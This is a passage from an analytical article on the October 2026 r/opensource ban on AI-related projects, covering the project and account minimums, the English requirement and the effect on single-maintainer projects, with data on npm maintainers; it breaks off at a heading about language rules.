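# The r/opensource ban on AI projects and its English requirement, October 2026

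## What r/opensource is and how Reddit forums are run

On 24 October 2026 a moderator of r/opensource, a forum for open-source software on the discussion site Reddit, announced that the forum would turn away any project that "uses AI, is made by AI, or is intended for AI". The moderator, who posts as Wolvereness, also set minimums for a project's age, contributors and existing community, and told people who do not speak English to find another forum. Zorz (2026), in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, called r/opensource Reddit's "catch-all forum for open source software", and that role is probably much of the reason the announcement made news outside Reddit.

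A volunteer could make that decision for a forum with several hundred thousand members because of the way Reddit divides authority over its site.

### Subreddits and their moderators

Reddit is a collection of forums called subreddits. Each has one subject, its own rules and a name that begins with "r/". In most subreddits, anyone with an account can post, comment and vote, and the votes move posts up or down the page. Reddit, the company, likened this arrangement to a democracy in a report it filed in California for the first half of 2024. The same report explains that the users who create and maintain a subreddit write and enforce its rules. Ordinary members vote on posts but do not elect those users.

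Reddit does not employ its moderators, or "mods". ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, describes them as volunteers who look after their own communities, and Reddit's "admins" as paid staff who enforce the site-wide rules. Reddit reports that moderators do most of the moderation within communities without the company's involvement, and calls this self-moderation the "most scalable solution" it has seen.

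Moderators have considerable power inside their own forum. According to MakeUseOf, a consumer technology site, their usual tasks are approving posts, removing those that break the rules, locking discussions so that nobody can add to them, banning users and appointing more moderators. In *Can I use Redact as mod tools on a sub-reddit I control?*, the makers of Redact, a clean-up tool, explain that moderators can remove a post from the subreddit but only its author can delete it. The difference hardly matters to a developer announcing a project, since a removed post no longer reaches the forum's readers.

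A moderator's ban applies to only one subreddit, so a banned user can still use the rest of Reddit, unlike someone whose account the admins have suspended. Banned users can message the moderators to appeal, unless the moderators also "mute" them, which blocks such messages. Virtual Curiosities' *Moderator (on Reddit)*, a page on a personal site that is very hostile to moderators, gives 30 days as the longest mute. It also complains that many moderators impose a permanent ban and the longest mute together for a first offence, but it gives no figures to support this.

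Section 8 of Reddit's User Agreement, in the version that took effect in September 2024, sets limits on moderators that are broadly worded and require little of them. Under the agreement, moderating is an "unofficial, voluntary position". Moderators may not take payment or favours from outsiders for moderating, or claim to act for Reddit. They may create and enforce rules for their subreddits, provided the rules do not conflict with the agreement, the Content Policy (Reddit's site-wide list of forbidden content and conduct) or the Moderator Code of Conduct, a separate set of expectations for moderators.

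Reddit can take away a person's moderator status at any time, for any reason or none, and can overturn a moderator's decision that it considers contrary to the interest of Reddit or its community. But it expressly disclaims any obligation to overturn decisions, so a developer whose post a moderator has removed can't demand that Reddit intervene. Section 8 also doesn't require a moderator to consult the members or the other moderators before changing the rules.

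Reddit also now bars anyone from moderating more than five subreddits that each draw over 100,000 visitors a week, according to Creator Handbook's *Reddit replaces subreddit subscriber counts with new engagement metrics*. Reddit expected the cap to affect about 0.1 percent of moderators. The cap keeps a few people from controlling many of the biggest forums, but it doesn't change a moderator's power within any single forum.

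### r/opensource before the ban

r/opensource describes itself as a subreddit for "everything open source related" and links to Wikipedia for what open source means. *A REDDIT community just banned AI projects and non-english speakers too* (El Khyat, 2026) describes it as a place where developers share projects and discuss software. Even before October 2026, the forum only allowed projects with a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative.

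Chinese coverage of the ban put r/opensource's membership at nearly 400,000. The Hive Index's *17 Open Source Software forum communities*, a directory page updated in June 2026, lists 373,000, so the larger figure is plausibly rounded up. *Reddit's Largest Open Source Community Dumbfounded By AI Ban* (Parker, 2026) calls it the largest open-source community on Reddit in its headline, but that holds only for forums about open source in general. The same directory lists 432,000 members for r/linux_gaming, a forum about playing games on Linux, an open-source operating system.

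A subreddit's members are the people who have subscribed to it, and many of them seldom visit or post. For that reason, Reddit has stopped displaying subscriber totals and now shows the number of different people who visited a subreddit over seven days, averaged over four weeks, along with a count of posts and comments. The audience for any one announcement on r/opensource was probably a small fraction of 373,000, and it depended on how many votes the post received in its first hours.

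Even a modest audience is worth having for a new open-source project, because almost nobody knows it exists at first. Most open-source software starts with one person, who puts the code on a public site such as GitHub, where others can read it, copy it and propose changes. Open Source Guides' *Spreading the word*, a handbook chapter for developers at this stage, describes their hope that people will use the project because it solves a problem for them, and that a few users will eventually become contributors, who write changes that the project accepts. The maintainer decides which changes go in and fixes the faults that users report.

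To find those first users, developers post announcements. Some post in specialist forums, where the readers of an announcement for a text-indexing tool, for example, are already interested in text indexing. Others post in general forums that accept all kinds of software, and r/opensource was one of the better-known ones. An announcement typically brings a handful of questions and a few people who try the program, and some of them stay if the maintainer treats them well.

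Popular AI (2026), in *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers*, calls the forum a "discovery channel" and argues that losing it deprives developers of a place to introduce a project, reach users and attract people who might help maintain it. Popular AI is a newsletter about running AI on one's own computer, so its readers are among the people the ban turned away. It has no measurements of how many users a project typically gained from a post on r/opensource. The argument is still sound, but the loss is limited. As the newsletter points out, one subreddit's rules do not remove a project's code from GitHub or keep it off the rest of Reddit. They also don't change the project's licence, which is what makes the software open source.

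### What makes software open source

A program's licence sets the terms on which its owner lets other people use it. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, maintains the Open Source Definition, a list of ten conditions that an open-source licence must meet. These include letting anyone pass the program on, free or for money, and letting anyone change it and distribute their changed versions. The source code, the human-readable text that programmers write and edit, must be available. The licence may not discriminate against any person, group or field of work, so a business or a genetics laboratory has the same rights as a hobbyist. A licence that passes the OSI's review against the list is an OSI licence.

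As Popular AI notes, the Open Source Definition sets no minimum for a project's age, number of contributors or popularity. It also has no rule about the tools used to write the code. A day-old project that one person generated with an LLM is therefore open source if the publisher has the right to license the code, supplies the source and attaches an OSI licence.

r/opensource can decline to list a program, but its posting rules cannot decide whether the program is open source. A licence that excluded people who do not speak English, or forbade using the program for AI, would fail the Open Source Definition's condition against discrimination. A forum with similar restrictions does not breach the Definition, because the conditions apply only to licences.

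People also use "open source" more loosely, to mean a way of working in which several people develop software in public over years, reading and correcting one another's changes. Pearl (2026), in *'Tokens Are Cheap'*, presents the moderators as seeing open source as "an idea more than it is a set of specs", and the announcement called AI "incongruent to this Open Source community". This view makes the minimums for contributors and community easier to understand. Someone who thinks of open source as a shared practice may see little of it in a week-old program with one author and no users, even if its licence qualifies as open source. Much of the quarrel over the ban comes from people using the phrase in different senses.

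Pearl gives the example of ArtCraft, a free recreation of Adobe Creative Suite, a set of commercial design programs. An AI system wrote ArtCraft to a person's instructions. The project is labeled open source and takes contributions from the public on GitHub, but under the new rules it could not appear on r/opensource.

People can also stretch the phrase in the other direction. Hobbyists in 2026 have been using AI to decompile video games, which means converting a program from a form only a computer can read into code that people can read and edit. Pearl reports that a common refrain online is "all games are now open source". Decompiling makes a game's code readable, but the game is still not open source under the Definition, because nobody with the right to license the code has done so.

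### The vocabulary of AI-made code

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces text and computer code in response to instructions. ChatGPT and Claude are products that run on LLMs. A programmer might give an LLM code that crashes whenever a file is empty and get back a corrected version with an explanation.

LLMs read and write in tokens, units of text that are often a short word or part of a longer one, and suppliers usually charge by the token. Fixing one small fault might take a few thousand tokens. Pearl writes that decompiling a whole game is for people who are able and willing to spend them in mass quantities. When Wolvereness wrote that "tokens are cheap", the comparison was between the price of computing and hours of a programmer's attention.

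Vibe coding is making software by telling an LLM what to build and accepting the code after reading little or none of it. Pearl gives ArtCraft as an example. A person can vibe code without knowing how to program, and judges the result mainly by whether it seems to work.

AI-assisted code is also written with the help of an LLM, perhaps most of it, but a person takes responsibility for the result. Some projects accept LLM code only on this condition. *Does F-Droid have a formal policy on libre "AI"'?*, a discussion on the forum of F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, quotes one set of contributor guidelines that allow code from an LLM as long as the submitter fully understands it and has carefully reviewed it. AI-assisted code differs from vibe-coded work in what the person did, which may not be visible in the finished code.

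"Slop" is a derogatory term for material that people produce in bulk with AI and with little care. In *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, Geerling, who manages more than 300 open-source projects, applies it to pull requests, the changes that outsiders propose to a project on GitHub. Geerling has seen more and more "AI slop PRs" and reports that the problem grew bad enough for GitHub to let projects turn off pull requests entirely. Someone can generate a proposed change in minutes, but a maintainer then has to read it closely to find out whether it is any good. Someone who uses an LLM heavily can still fairly object to having their work called "slop", because the word implies carelessness.

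The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. A developer might use it to write a small program that lets an LLM search a calendar or look up a project's open bug reports. The program may contain no AI-written code and do nothing that anyone would call AI, but it is made for an LLM to use. Pearl takes the ban on projects "intended for AI" to cover MCP software even when it is written entirely by hand.

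## The rules announced on 24 October 2026 and the reasons given

Wolvereness titled the post of 24 October "Your tokens aren't valuable: No more AI", but software written entirely by hand can also break several of the rules.

### The rules and their penalties

Reporters summarised the post differently. Parker counts four main rules, on age, contributors, English and AI. Velasco (2026), in *Reddit Open Source Forum Bans AI And Demands Users Speak English*, adds that a project can't be a capstone, the large piece of work students hand in at the end of a course. Popular AI also lists a ban on recruiting helpers, and Zorz explains the penalty for asking for an exception. The table combines these accounts with Pearl's. Words in quotation marks are Wolvereness's own.

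| Rule | Wording or content | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| AI projects | No project that "uses AI, is made by AI, or is intended for AI" | "Not welcome"; moderators remove posts at their discretion |
| Project's age | At least "1 year old" and actively maintained | The author may not advertise the project |
| Contributors | "Subjectively 3+" | The same |
| Community | The project must already have one | The same |
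| Student work | No capstones or other common school-style projects | The same |
| Licence | An OSI licence (older rule) | The same |
| Reddit account | At least a year old, with "significant Reddit contributions" (older rule) | The account's owner may not advertise a project |
| Recruiting | No requests for maintainers or contributors | Such requests are not welcome |
| English | "If you don't speak English, you need to find a different community" | The person has to go elsewhere |
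| Exceptions | No asking for one after trying to post | Permanent ban and a mute |
| Registered nonprofits | May skip the project and account minimums | Only with approval beforehand |

According to Popular AI, the project minimums apply to people advertising a project. A member who wants to compare two licences or argue about a news story doesn't need a project with three contributors. The English rule is wider because Wolvereness addressed it to people, not just their announcements.

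According to the newsletter Popular AI, two of the conditions were already in force before October 2026, the OSI licence and the year-old account with significant activity. Pearl lists the account rule among the new ones, probably because Wolvereness set out old and new conditions together. Popular AI is more likely to be right, since it published four days after Pearl and drew the distinction deliberately. If so, a developer with a three-month-old account could not have announced a project in September either.

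### What the AI ban covers

"Made by AI" refers to where the code came from, and "intended for AI" to what the program is for, which is why Pearl reads the second phrase as covering hand-written MCP software. "Uses AI" is the loosest of the three. Popular AI points out that it could describe a developer who had an LLM generate most of a project, one who asked an LLM to review a single function, or a program that includes speech recognition. Wolvereness did not specify in the rule which of these it covered, and that omission led to the argument over the Linux kernel.

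Pearl also reports that projects must not make "obvious" use of AI. The qualification matters because moderators see the announcement and the public code but not the developer at work. Developers who state that an LLM wrote a tenth of their code give moderators a reason to remove the post, which they could avoid by saying nothing and tidying up the code. The ban is therefore easier to enforce against developers who disclose their use of AI, which gives them a motive to hide it.

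One user asked how the moderators would tell vibe-coded projects from those whose developers only use an LLM to look for bugs. Zorz quotes Wolvereness's answer: "There's no 'objective' way to implement this policy." The moderator had worded the rule to leave removals to moderators' discretion. According to PC Format's Polish report *Moderatorzy Reddita zakazują projektów open source z AI* (2026), a moderator told users in the comments that there was room for nuance, for example with software that generates captions automatically.

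This discretion has some merit, because a rule that listed every permitted use of an LLM would be long, and people would quickly find ways around it. But a developer who reads r/opensource's rule before posting can't tell from the wording whether a project will pass, and two moderators could reasonably decide the same case differently.

### Minimums for projects and accounts

Most of the project minimums also require judgement, though they look more exact than the AI ban. A project must be a year old and actively maintained, but a small program that works and has long needed no changes might not count as actively maintained. Wolvereness gave no figure for the existing community a project needs. The word "subjectively" before "3+" presumably lets a moderator ignore a contributor who once corrected a spelling mistake, or accept a project with only two very active contributors.

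These conditions make sense as a quick way to check whether anyone has put sustained work into a project, though on their face they have nothing to do with AI, and Pearl describes the age limits as unrelated to it. A GitHub page shows who changed a project and when, so a moderator can check the project's age and contributors in about a minute. Working out whether an LLM wrote the code takes far longer, and the answer may still be wrong. Someone can also buy enough tokens to produce a large program in an afternoon, but that doesn't give the program a year of other people using it and sending in fixes.

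The age requirement will probably become less useful against AI-made projects. A program written by an LLM in the autumn of 2025 was already a year old when Wolvereness posted the rules, and would meet the requirement if its owner had maintained it. The contributor and community minimums should stay useful longer because they depend on other people being interested in the project.

Popular AI objects that a year of history and a count of contributors are easy to measure but don't establish whether code is trustworthy. That is true, and it would be a serious fault in a test of quality. But to cut the number of announcements, the minimums only need to be quick to apply and hard to fake. They also remove good software that is new or has only one author.

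The ban on recruiting makes that drawback worse. Maintainers could previously ask r/opensource's members for help, but under the new rules a project with two contributors can't use the forum to look for a third.

The account minimum works similarly to the project minimums. Anyone, including a person the moderators have just banned, can open a new Reddit account in a few minutes, but the account takes a year to meet the minimum. The requirement for "significant Reddit contributions" goes further, because the account holder must also have taken part in the site. This favours people who used Reddit before they had something to announce over the many capable programmers who did not.

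### English, exceptions and nonprofits

Pearl also places the English rule among those unrelated to AI, but the reason Wolvereness gave for it was entirely about AI. He said the moderators "cannot distinguish between AI-written and AI-translated". Velasco quotes a second reason, that people who don't speak English can't check whether the translation is correct. The first reason depends on treating a post written by an LLM as unacceptable in itself, even when the software it describes is not AI-made. A developer might write every line of a program by hand and have an LLM translate the announcement, and a moderator could not tell that post from one an LLM had written from nothing.

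Velasco describes the change as a ban on posts in other languages, but the quoted sentence is about which language a person speaks. A strict reading would exclude a developer who speaks no English, even if a bilingual friend translated the announcement. It would seem not to exclude a fluent English speaker who drafted a post in Portuguese and used a translation tool, although the moderators would have just as much trouble telling that post from an AI-written one. Whether the moderators could have handled the problem more fairly became one of the main points of dispute.

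The harshest penalty is for asking for an exception after trying to post. Zorz reports a permanent ban, and Popular AI reports a mute as well. As reporters describe the rule, a developer who asked the moderators before trying to post would not obviously break it. But Wolvereness announced a way to ask in advance only for registered nonprofits, and Popular AI notes that an ordinary solo maintainer has no equivalent.

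Approved registered nonprofits can skip the minimums for projects and accounts. This would help a foundation that maintains a well-known program but has to open a new Reddit account to announce a release. Neither Zorz nor Popular AI extends the waiver to the AI ban, so a foundation whose programmers use LLMs would still depend on a moderator's discretion. Moderators can also check registration quickly, and few people would set up a nonprofit just to post on Reddit.

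### The reasons Wolvereness gave

Wolvereness gave one reason about what open source is and others about effort. The first is that AI "as it exists today" is "incongruent" to the community, which the moderator states without argument in the passages that reporters quoted. The phrase "as it exists today" leaves open whether a different kind of AI might be acceptable, but Wolvereness did not say what would have to change. An LLM trained only on code whose authors had agreed to it would address one common complaint about AI, while a cheaper LLM would make another worse.

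On effort, Wolvereness wrote that tokens are cheap and that "we don't care how many you spent". When a program took months to write, its existence was some evidence that its author cared about it and would probably still be fixing faults the following year, so readers could reasonably give its announcement a few minutes. An LLM can now produce a program of the same size in a day, so a program's existence is much weaker evidence of either, and readers have to look for other signs of commitment.

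This argument supports the minimums for age, contributors and community, which are all signs of commitment. It gives much less support to the exclusion of projects "intended for AI". A programmer who spent two years writing an MCP program by hand has put in as much effort as anyone else on the forum, so that part of the ban has to be justified by the claim that AI doesn't belong there.

### Twenty messages a day

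The only figure reporters give for the moderators' workload is an estimated 20 messages a day from people asking for exceptions. Zorz links this estimate to the permanent ban for such requests. If a moderator, whom Reddit does not pay, spent three minutes reading each message, looking at the project and replying, the requests would take an hour a day.

The hour may also have fallen largely on one person. According to Popular AI, Dan Brown, another r/opensource moderator, credited Wolvereness with most of the difficult moderation work. That work can wear out a single volunteer far more easily than a team of ten, so it isn't surprising that someone in that position would choose a penalty that stops people from writing at all.

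The estimate covers messages from people who tried to post and wanted the moderators to make an exception, so it is not a count of AI-made projects. Some people may have written more than once, and others whose posts failed presumably gave up without writing. It is also unclear whether Wolvereness was describing messages already received or predicting what the new rules would bring. Messages received before the AI ban existed could not have asked for an exception to it, so many of them were probably about the older rules, above all the account minimum.

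AI could still be causing the messages. An LLM lets people who have never written software or used Reddit make a program and look for somewhere to announce it. They would immediately run into the account minimum and might well write to complain. This is a plausible explanation for the 20 messages a day, but the estimate alone can't confirm it, because a developer who wrote a program by hand and had just joined Reddit would send the same message.

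Without a deterrent, the new rules would probably also have brought Wolvereness more requests in November than in October, because they disqualified many projects that had qualified before. A mute alone would have stopped each person from writing again for a few weeks at most, and they could still have taken part in the forum. The permanent ban goes further, and its main use is to deter people who have not written yet.

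It also makes mistakes harder to correct. The moderators have no objective test for AI use, so they will sometimes remove a hand-written project by mistake. An author who points out the error isn't asking for an exception, but has to trust a tired, busy moderator to see the difference. A cautious author would say nothing, and the moderators would never learn how often they had been wrong.

### Evidence of a flood of AI-made projects

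Velasco attributes the ban to an "explosion of open-source projects" caused by AI-generated code, from PC ports of old console games to free alternatives to expensive commercial software. Pearl describes r/decomps, a subreddit for decompiled programs, as inundated with AI. Neither gives a count. There is also no known public count of the posts that r/opensource's moderators removed before the ban, or of how many were AI-made, so the claim that AI posts flooded r/opensource has to rest on evidence from elsewhere.

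In June 2025, a moderator of the subreddit for the Go programming language described the problem in detail in *AI and Programming Language Communities*. The moderator starts with a difficulty older than LLMs, which is that in any forum where people help each other with programming, far more people want help than are willing to give it. The moderator thinks of this as a balance between those who ask for attention and those who provide it.

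Forums used to keep the balance by expecting people to put some work into a question before asking it, and by writing up answers to the most common questions so that members could point newcomers to them. When the balance fails, the few people who answer questions lose their time, then lose their patience and leave, which makes the shortage worse. The moderator thinks telling them to be more patient doesn't work, because they are volunteers and can stop coming.

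AI upsets this balance because it makes asking for attention easier without increasing the supply. A person can have an LLM write both a program and a long description of it, then post the description and leave readers to work out whether the program is useful. The Go moderator complains of two-day-old projects with three commits (recorded changes to the code) whose authors call them reliable, robust and scalable. People now use LLMs to write project descriptions, and the moderator strongly suspects, but can't prove, that this isn't improving the descriptions.

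The Go moderators responded by asking posters for more effort. Authors should state what a post is for, such as getting a review or finding testers, and how much AI they used. They should also be able to back up their claims about the software and keep the post short. The moderators weigh these things together, so a post that misses one may well stay up. They also reserve the right to remove purely vibe-coded projects, because they no longer consider another caching library an achievement when anyone can make one. Wolvereness gave a similar reason in the remark about tokens.

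The two subreddits started from a similar point but arrived at very different rules. The Go moderator wrote that "AI is the reason for that imbalance, but the imbalance is the problem", and declined to treat the use of AI in code as an automatic disqualification. Authors on the Go subreddit are supposed to disclose their use of AI, whereas the r/opensource ban gives authors a strong reason to conceal it. If a forum needs to protect scarce attention, it has reason to object to a rambling post about a hand-written program, but not to a short, honest post about a carefully reviewed AI-assisted one. The need to protect attention therefore doesn't justify a complete ban on AI alone.

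Wolvereness could fairly reply that the r/opensource moderators don't have time to weigh every post on several points. That is a good defence of the minimums for age and contributors but a poor one of the AI ban, because by Wolvereness's own account the ban also requires a judgement in each case.

The Go account explains how AI can overload a forum, but it contains no figures and describes a forum unlike r/opensource. Many posts in a programming language forum are questions that need an expert's answer. People who announce a program on r/opensource mostly want others to look at it and perhaps try it, and members can easily scroll past. The burden there would fall more on the moderators, who have to look at everything that might break a rule, and on people announcing other projects, whose posts drop out of sight sooner when there are more of them.

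Moderators across Reddit were reacting to AI by then. *Dataset reveals how Reddit communities are adapting to AI* (Stanley, 2025) describes a Cornell Tech project in which researchers collected the rules of more than 300,000 public subreddits and reported on how communities were changing them to deal with a surge in AI-generated content. The dataset can show how common AI rules are and what they forbid, but not how much AI-made material any one subreddit received, since moderators may adopt a rule after many bad posts, after a few, or because they expect trouble. The dataset also appeared a year and a half before the r/opensource ban, and LLMs became much better at writing whole programs in that time.

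A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. A release is a version that developers offer for others to use, so it is closer than coding activity to what people announce on r/opensource. If announcements had grown at the same rate as releases, a moderator who used to see ten a day would now see thirteen, a modest increase in work.

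Announcements could easily have grown faster than releases. A vibe coder can post about a project an hour after starting it and never make a formal release. People who couldn't program a few years ago now also have something to announce, and they may be keener to post than an experienced developer with the same program. Given the study, it would be unwise to assume that three times as much code means three times as many posts, but the study doesn't show how many posts r/opensource received.

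Maintainers disagree about how bad a related problem is, that of handling code changes proposed by strangers. Geerling, who reported a rise in "AI slop" pull requests, says the difficulty is that the people who review code don't have unlimited time and money, as AI companies seem to. Geerling also rejects the suggestion that AI could take over the reviewing. Willison, who maintains an open-source project called LLM, has had a much easier time. One release included fixes from 12 authors, almost all AI-assisted, and reviewing them took less effort than Willison expected. Willison uses commercial LLMs to pick out the most useful proposals and treats each one as a bug report with an example attached, sometimes writing a different fix.

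Twelve authors is a small number, and Willison is unusually practised with these tools. Still, the example shows that how much work AI-made submissions create depends partly on how the recipient handles them. r/opensource's moderators could in principle have an LLM sort announcements, although that would be awkward in a forum that considers AI incompatible with its values. A simple script without AI could check a project's licence, age and number of contributors.

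Each pull request also takes more work to review than an announcement. Maintainers have to read every proposed change closely because they must deal with the problems a bad one causes, whereas a poor announcement only wastes some readers' time. Geerling's experience is good evidence that AI has increased the number of careless submissions to open-source projects, but weaker evidence about how much work a forum moderator has to do.

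Some projects have reduced the number of submissions by restricting who can make them. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, reports that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying people who report security flaws. GitHub now lets maintainers accept proposed changes only from collaborators, people already trusted to change a project's code directly. Chiang argues that such limits reduce the number of poor submissions but don't solve the problem of trust. In two well-known attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, the harmful code came from developer accounts that others already trusted. r/opensource's minimums of a year of history and three contributors have the same limitation. They will keep most hastily made projects off the forum, but a reader who installs one of the remaining programs still has to decide whether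 to trust the people behind it.

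## Projects with a single maintainer

Some people who objected to the new rules had written software with no connection to AI. One of them, a Reddit user called bikes-n-math, had maintained a software package for nine years. According to Zorz and Parker, it had more than 300 stars, or public bookmarks, on GitHub. The maintainer had resolved dozens of bug reports and requests, and wrote that the package used "exactly zero AI". It no longer qualified for r/opensource because bikes-n-math was its only contributor.

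### An old project and a new one

The table shows how the project rules apply to this package and to an invented example, in which two friends have spent three months hand-coding a program that sorts scanned receipts.

| Rule | bikes-n-math's package | The two friends' program |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Passes | Passes |
| A year old and actively maintained | Passes, at nine years | Fails for another nine months |
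| About three contributors | Fails, with one | Probably fails, with two |
| Existing community | Probably passes | Fails |
| No school-style projects | Passes | Passes, unless they wrote it for a course |
| OSI licence | Presumably passes | Passes if they attach one |

bikes-n-math's package clearly fails only one rule, and its author can't fix that by working harder on it. The community rule is the other doubtful one. Stars are weak evidence of a community, since a star costs one click and many people who give one never run the program. The resolved issues are better evidence, because somebody usually has to use a program before finding fault with it. But reporting a fault doesn't put anyone on GitHub's list of contributors, which covers people whose changes went into the code.

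A project can have a single contributor for nine years for good reasons. It may be so small that nobody else needs to work on it. The maintainer may read other people's proposals and then write a different fix, as Willison sometimes does. Other maintainers have stopped taking proposals. Geerling expects more projects to turn off pull requests because of AI slop, and a project that does so will struggle to reach three contributors. Its maintainer could then fail r/opensource's test because of a precaution against the same material that r/opensource wants to keep out.

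The contributor minimum is "subjective", so a moderator could still allow bikes-n-math's package. But asking for an exception after a failed post results in a permanent ban, and only registered nonprofits can ask for approval before posting.

bikes-n-math can't use that route, even if the package has never earned any money. A registered nonprofit is an organisation with legal paperwork, and an individual can't register as one. The maintainer would have to found an organisation, usually with a board and yearly filings, or persuade an existing foundation to adopt the package. Either would be a lot of trouble for one Reddit post. The exemption also depends on who publishes the software and not on the software itself. A foundation could apply to announce a month-old program by a single employee, while the author of a nine-year-old program could not.

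The two friends' program will be old enough in nine months if they keep working on it, but waiting won't bring them users and contributors. People have to hear about the program first, and r/opensource was one place where they might have. Popular AI calls this a trap, because a young team needs users and collaborators to become established but can't look for them on the forum until it is established. Even after the friends qualify to announce their program, the ban on recruiting will stop them from asking for helpers.

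A single maintainer could still post in a forum about bookkeeping or ask colleagues to try the program, and return in a year with five contributors. That would be fairly easy for someone who works at a software company or already has a following, but harder for a student who knows no other programmers. Meeting the contributor and community rules therefore depends partly on whom a developer knows.

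A forum can reasonably limit itself to news of established projects and leave new ones to find their first users elsewhere, but it doesn't have to do this to respond to AI. According to *AI and Programming Language Communities*, the Go subreddit still has room for early projects "seeking testers and collaborators".

### How common single maintainers are

bikes-n-math's situation is the usual one in open source. Josh Bressers, who writes about software security, made a count for Open Source Security (2025) using data from ecosyste.ms, a service that catalogues open-source projects. Of 11.8 million projects, about 7 million had one maintainer. The number of maintainers was unknown for another 4 million, so among the projects with a known number, about nine in ten had just one.

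Most of those 7 million are presumably programs that hardly anyone uses. To see whether popular software was different, Bressers looked at npm, the registry where programmers download ready-made JavaScript packages. About 13,000 packages had more than a million downloads that month, and about half of those had a single maintainer. The pattern clearly changed only among the ten packages with over a billion downloads, nine of which had more than one maintainer. Bressers also found that npm's roughly 4 million single-maintainer packages belonged to only about 900,000 people, so many of these people maintain several packages.

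Later counts also found many single maintainers, though the details differ. Commit's *State of npm Supply Chain Trust* (2026) reports that seven of the ten most downloaded npm packages had one maintainer, which is hard to reconcile with Bressers's one in ten. Download figures and lists of maintainers change, and a few changes can greatly alter a count of ten packages, but the two counts may also have used different methods. Commit makes a tool for scoring how far packages can be trusted, so it has some interest in alarming results. Its report also attributes 47 percent of all npm downloads to single-maintainer packages, but it examined only the top 100 packages, so the figure is more likely their share of downloads within that group.

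*The question nobody asks* finds that 16 of 41 well-known packages, or 39 percent, had a single maintainer in npm's records from 17 April 2026. The 16 include date-fns, with 78 million weekly downloads, and sharp, with 51 million.

Single-maintainer projects were also common long before vibe coding. Increment's *The rise of few-maintainer projects* cites a 2014 Bocoup study in which 93 percent of npm modules had just one maintainer. A lone maintainer is therefore weak evidence that an LLM wrote the code.

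These figures don't show how many projects would fail r/opensource's rule, because they count maintainers and the rule counts contributors. Bressers doesn't define "maintainer". Commit's *I scored the top packages in npm, PyPI, Cargo, and Go* gives its most serious warning to heavily downloaded packages for which only one person has the credentials to publish a new version. Hundreds of people may have written code for such a package. The April 2026 list shows two maintainers for Vue, a popular framework for building web pages, though far more people have worked on it.

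Commit found the single-publisher pattern in the registries for JavaScript, Python and Rust but not in Go. Go developers don't upload their packages to a central registry, so the difference probably reflects how people publish Go code more than how many people write it.

The share of projects on r/opensource with too few contributors could therefore be well below nine in ten. It is probably still a majority, since most little-used packages never receive changes from anyone but their author.

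### The minimums as tests of quality

The best argument for the minimums is that they take about a minute to check, and a program one person generated over a weekend fails on both age and contributors. The Go moderator also saw "no choice but to raise the bar" for people who ask for a forum's attention. The minimums are crude and turn away some good projects, but their authors wouldn't gain much from a forum so full of announcements that nobody reads them.

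In Bressers's data, about nine in ten projects have one maintainer, but only half of the popular npm packages do. If npm is like the rest of the catalogue, a package with several maintainers is roughly nine times as likely to be popular as a package with one. This must be partly because popular packages attract helpers, and popularity isn't the same as quality. Still, someone who knew nothing else about two packages would do better to choose the one with more maintainers.

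*A first look at an emerging model of community organizations* (2020) finds that a significant proportion of the packages other software depends on have only one maintainer, who can drop out at any time. If the maintainer of a heavily used package quits, every project that relies on it is at risk. One remedy is a fork, a copy of the code that other people continue to develop. Anyone who builds on bikes-n-math's package takes this risk, though nine years of fixes is fairly good evidence that its maintainer won't quit soon.

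However, the rule's contributor count is a poor guide to that risk. Two people who each corrected a spelling mistake five years ago would bring bikes-n-math's package up to three contributors, but neither would necessarily be able or willing to take it over. Popular AI argues that requiring three contributors does not improve a utility that one person has kept secure and working for years. Bressers counted about 6,500 npm packages with one maintainer and over a million monthly downloads. Those whose maintainer also wrote all the code would fail the rule regardless of quality.

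The requirement for active maintenance is better justified. *weekend at bernies* (2026) classes 12.1 percent of 5,874 critical code repositories as dead, 20.2 percent as dormant, and 48.8 percent as active. If even important projects die this often, readers benefit from a forum that excludes abandoned ones.

A moderator can't always tell an abandoned program from a finished one. Bressers (2026) reports that more than half of the 10 million projects in ecosyste.ms had gone two years without an update, and that some people replied that much of this software was "done". *showing our work* (2026) gives examples from Python. An automated check of 90 days of GitHub activity gives a score of zero to finished packages such as six and idna. At least 90,000 other packages depend on each of them, directly or indirectly. r/opensource set no such time limit, so a moderator could be more lenient. Maintainers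 of finished programs also have less to announce, which limits the harm of a wrong judgment.

Activity is also becoming easier to fake. The same post warns that bots and scheduled AI agents can keep a project's activity graph green when no human is reading the code. A project where an LLM makes a small change every night would look better maintained than bikes-n-math's to a moderator who only glanced at the graph.

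Contributors are not much harder to fake. One person can open two more GitHub accounts and accept a small change from each. Git, the program that records changes to code, also lets its user enter any author name and date, so a week-old project can show a year of history by three people. A careful moderator might notice that the project's GitHub page is only a week old, or that two of the contributors have never done anything else, but checking takes more than a minute, and the main advantage of the minimums was speed. An existing community can be faked the same way, since extra accounts can also give stars and report invented faults. A new Reddit account has to wait a year, but a person can open one now and use it later, or buy an old one.

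Few people would probably go to such lengths for one announcement on a subreddit. The minimums should work well against someone who makes a program in a day, posts it the next and loses interest when the post is removed. They work badly against anyone prepared to lie, and they don't exclude a carelessly made program that is a year old and has three real contributors. An honest lone maintainer can't pass without finding two more people.

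Much of that unfairness comes from requiring a project to pass every test. r/opensource could instead weigh the minimums together, as the Go moderators do with their own criteria. It could keep its checks quick by, for instance, accepting projects that meet any two of the minimums for age, contributors and community. The weekend program would still fail all three. The two friends would have to wait another nine months and find some users, but they wouldn't need a third programmer. bikes-n-math could post straight away, because nine years' maintenance would meet the age minimum and the people who had reported all those issues would meet the community one.

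## Developers who write English through translation

Even a project that meets every minimum for age, contributors and community can be unwelcome on r/opensource if its author doesn't speak English. Wolvereness justified this by saying that the moderators can't tell AI-translated posts from AI-written ones and that people who don't speak English can't check a translation.

Wallen, in *r/opensource Bans AI-Assisted and AI-Related Projects*, quotes another part of the announcement, which says that people who post or comment with LLM output "will never be welcome back". The quoted passage makes no exception for translation. Read literally, it could permanently bar a Brazilian programmer who had an LLM translate one helpful comment, even if they had never announced a project on the forum.

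### Three different language rules

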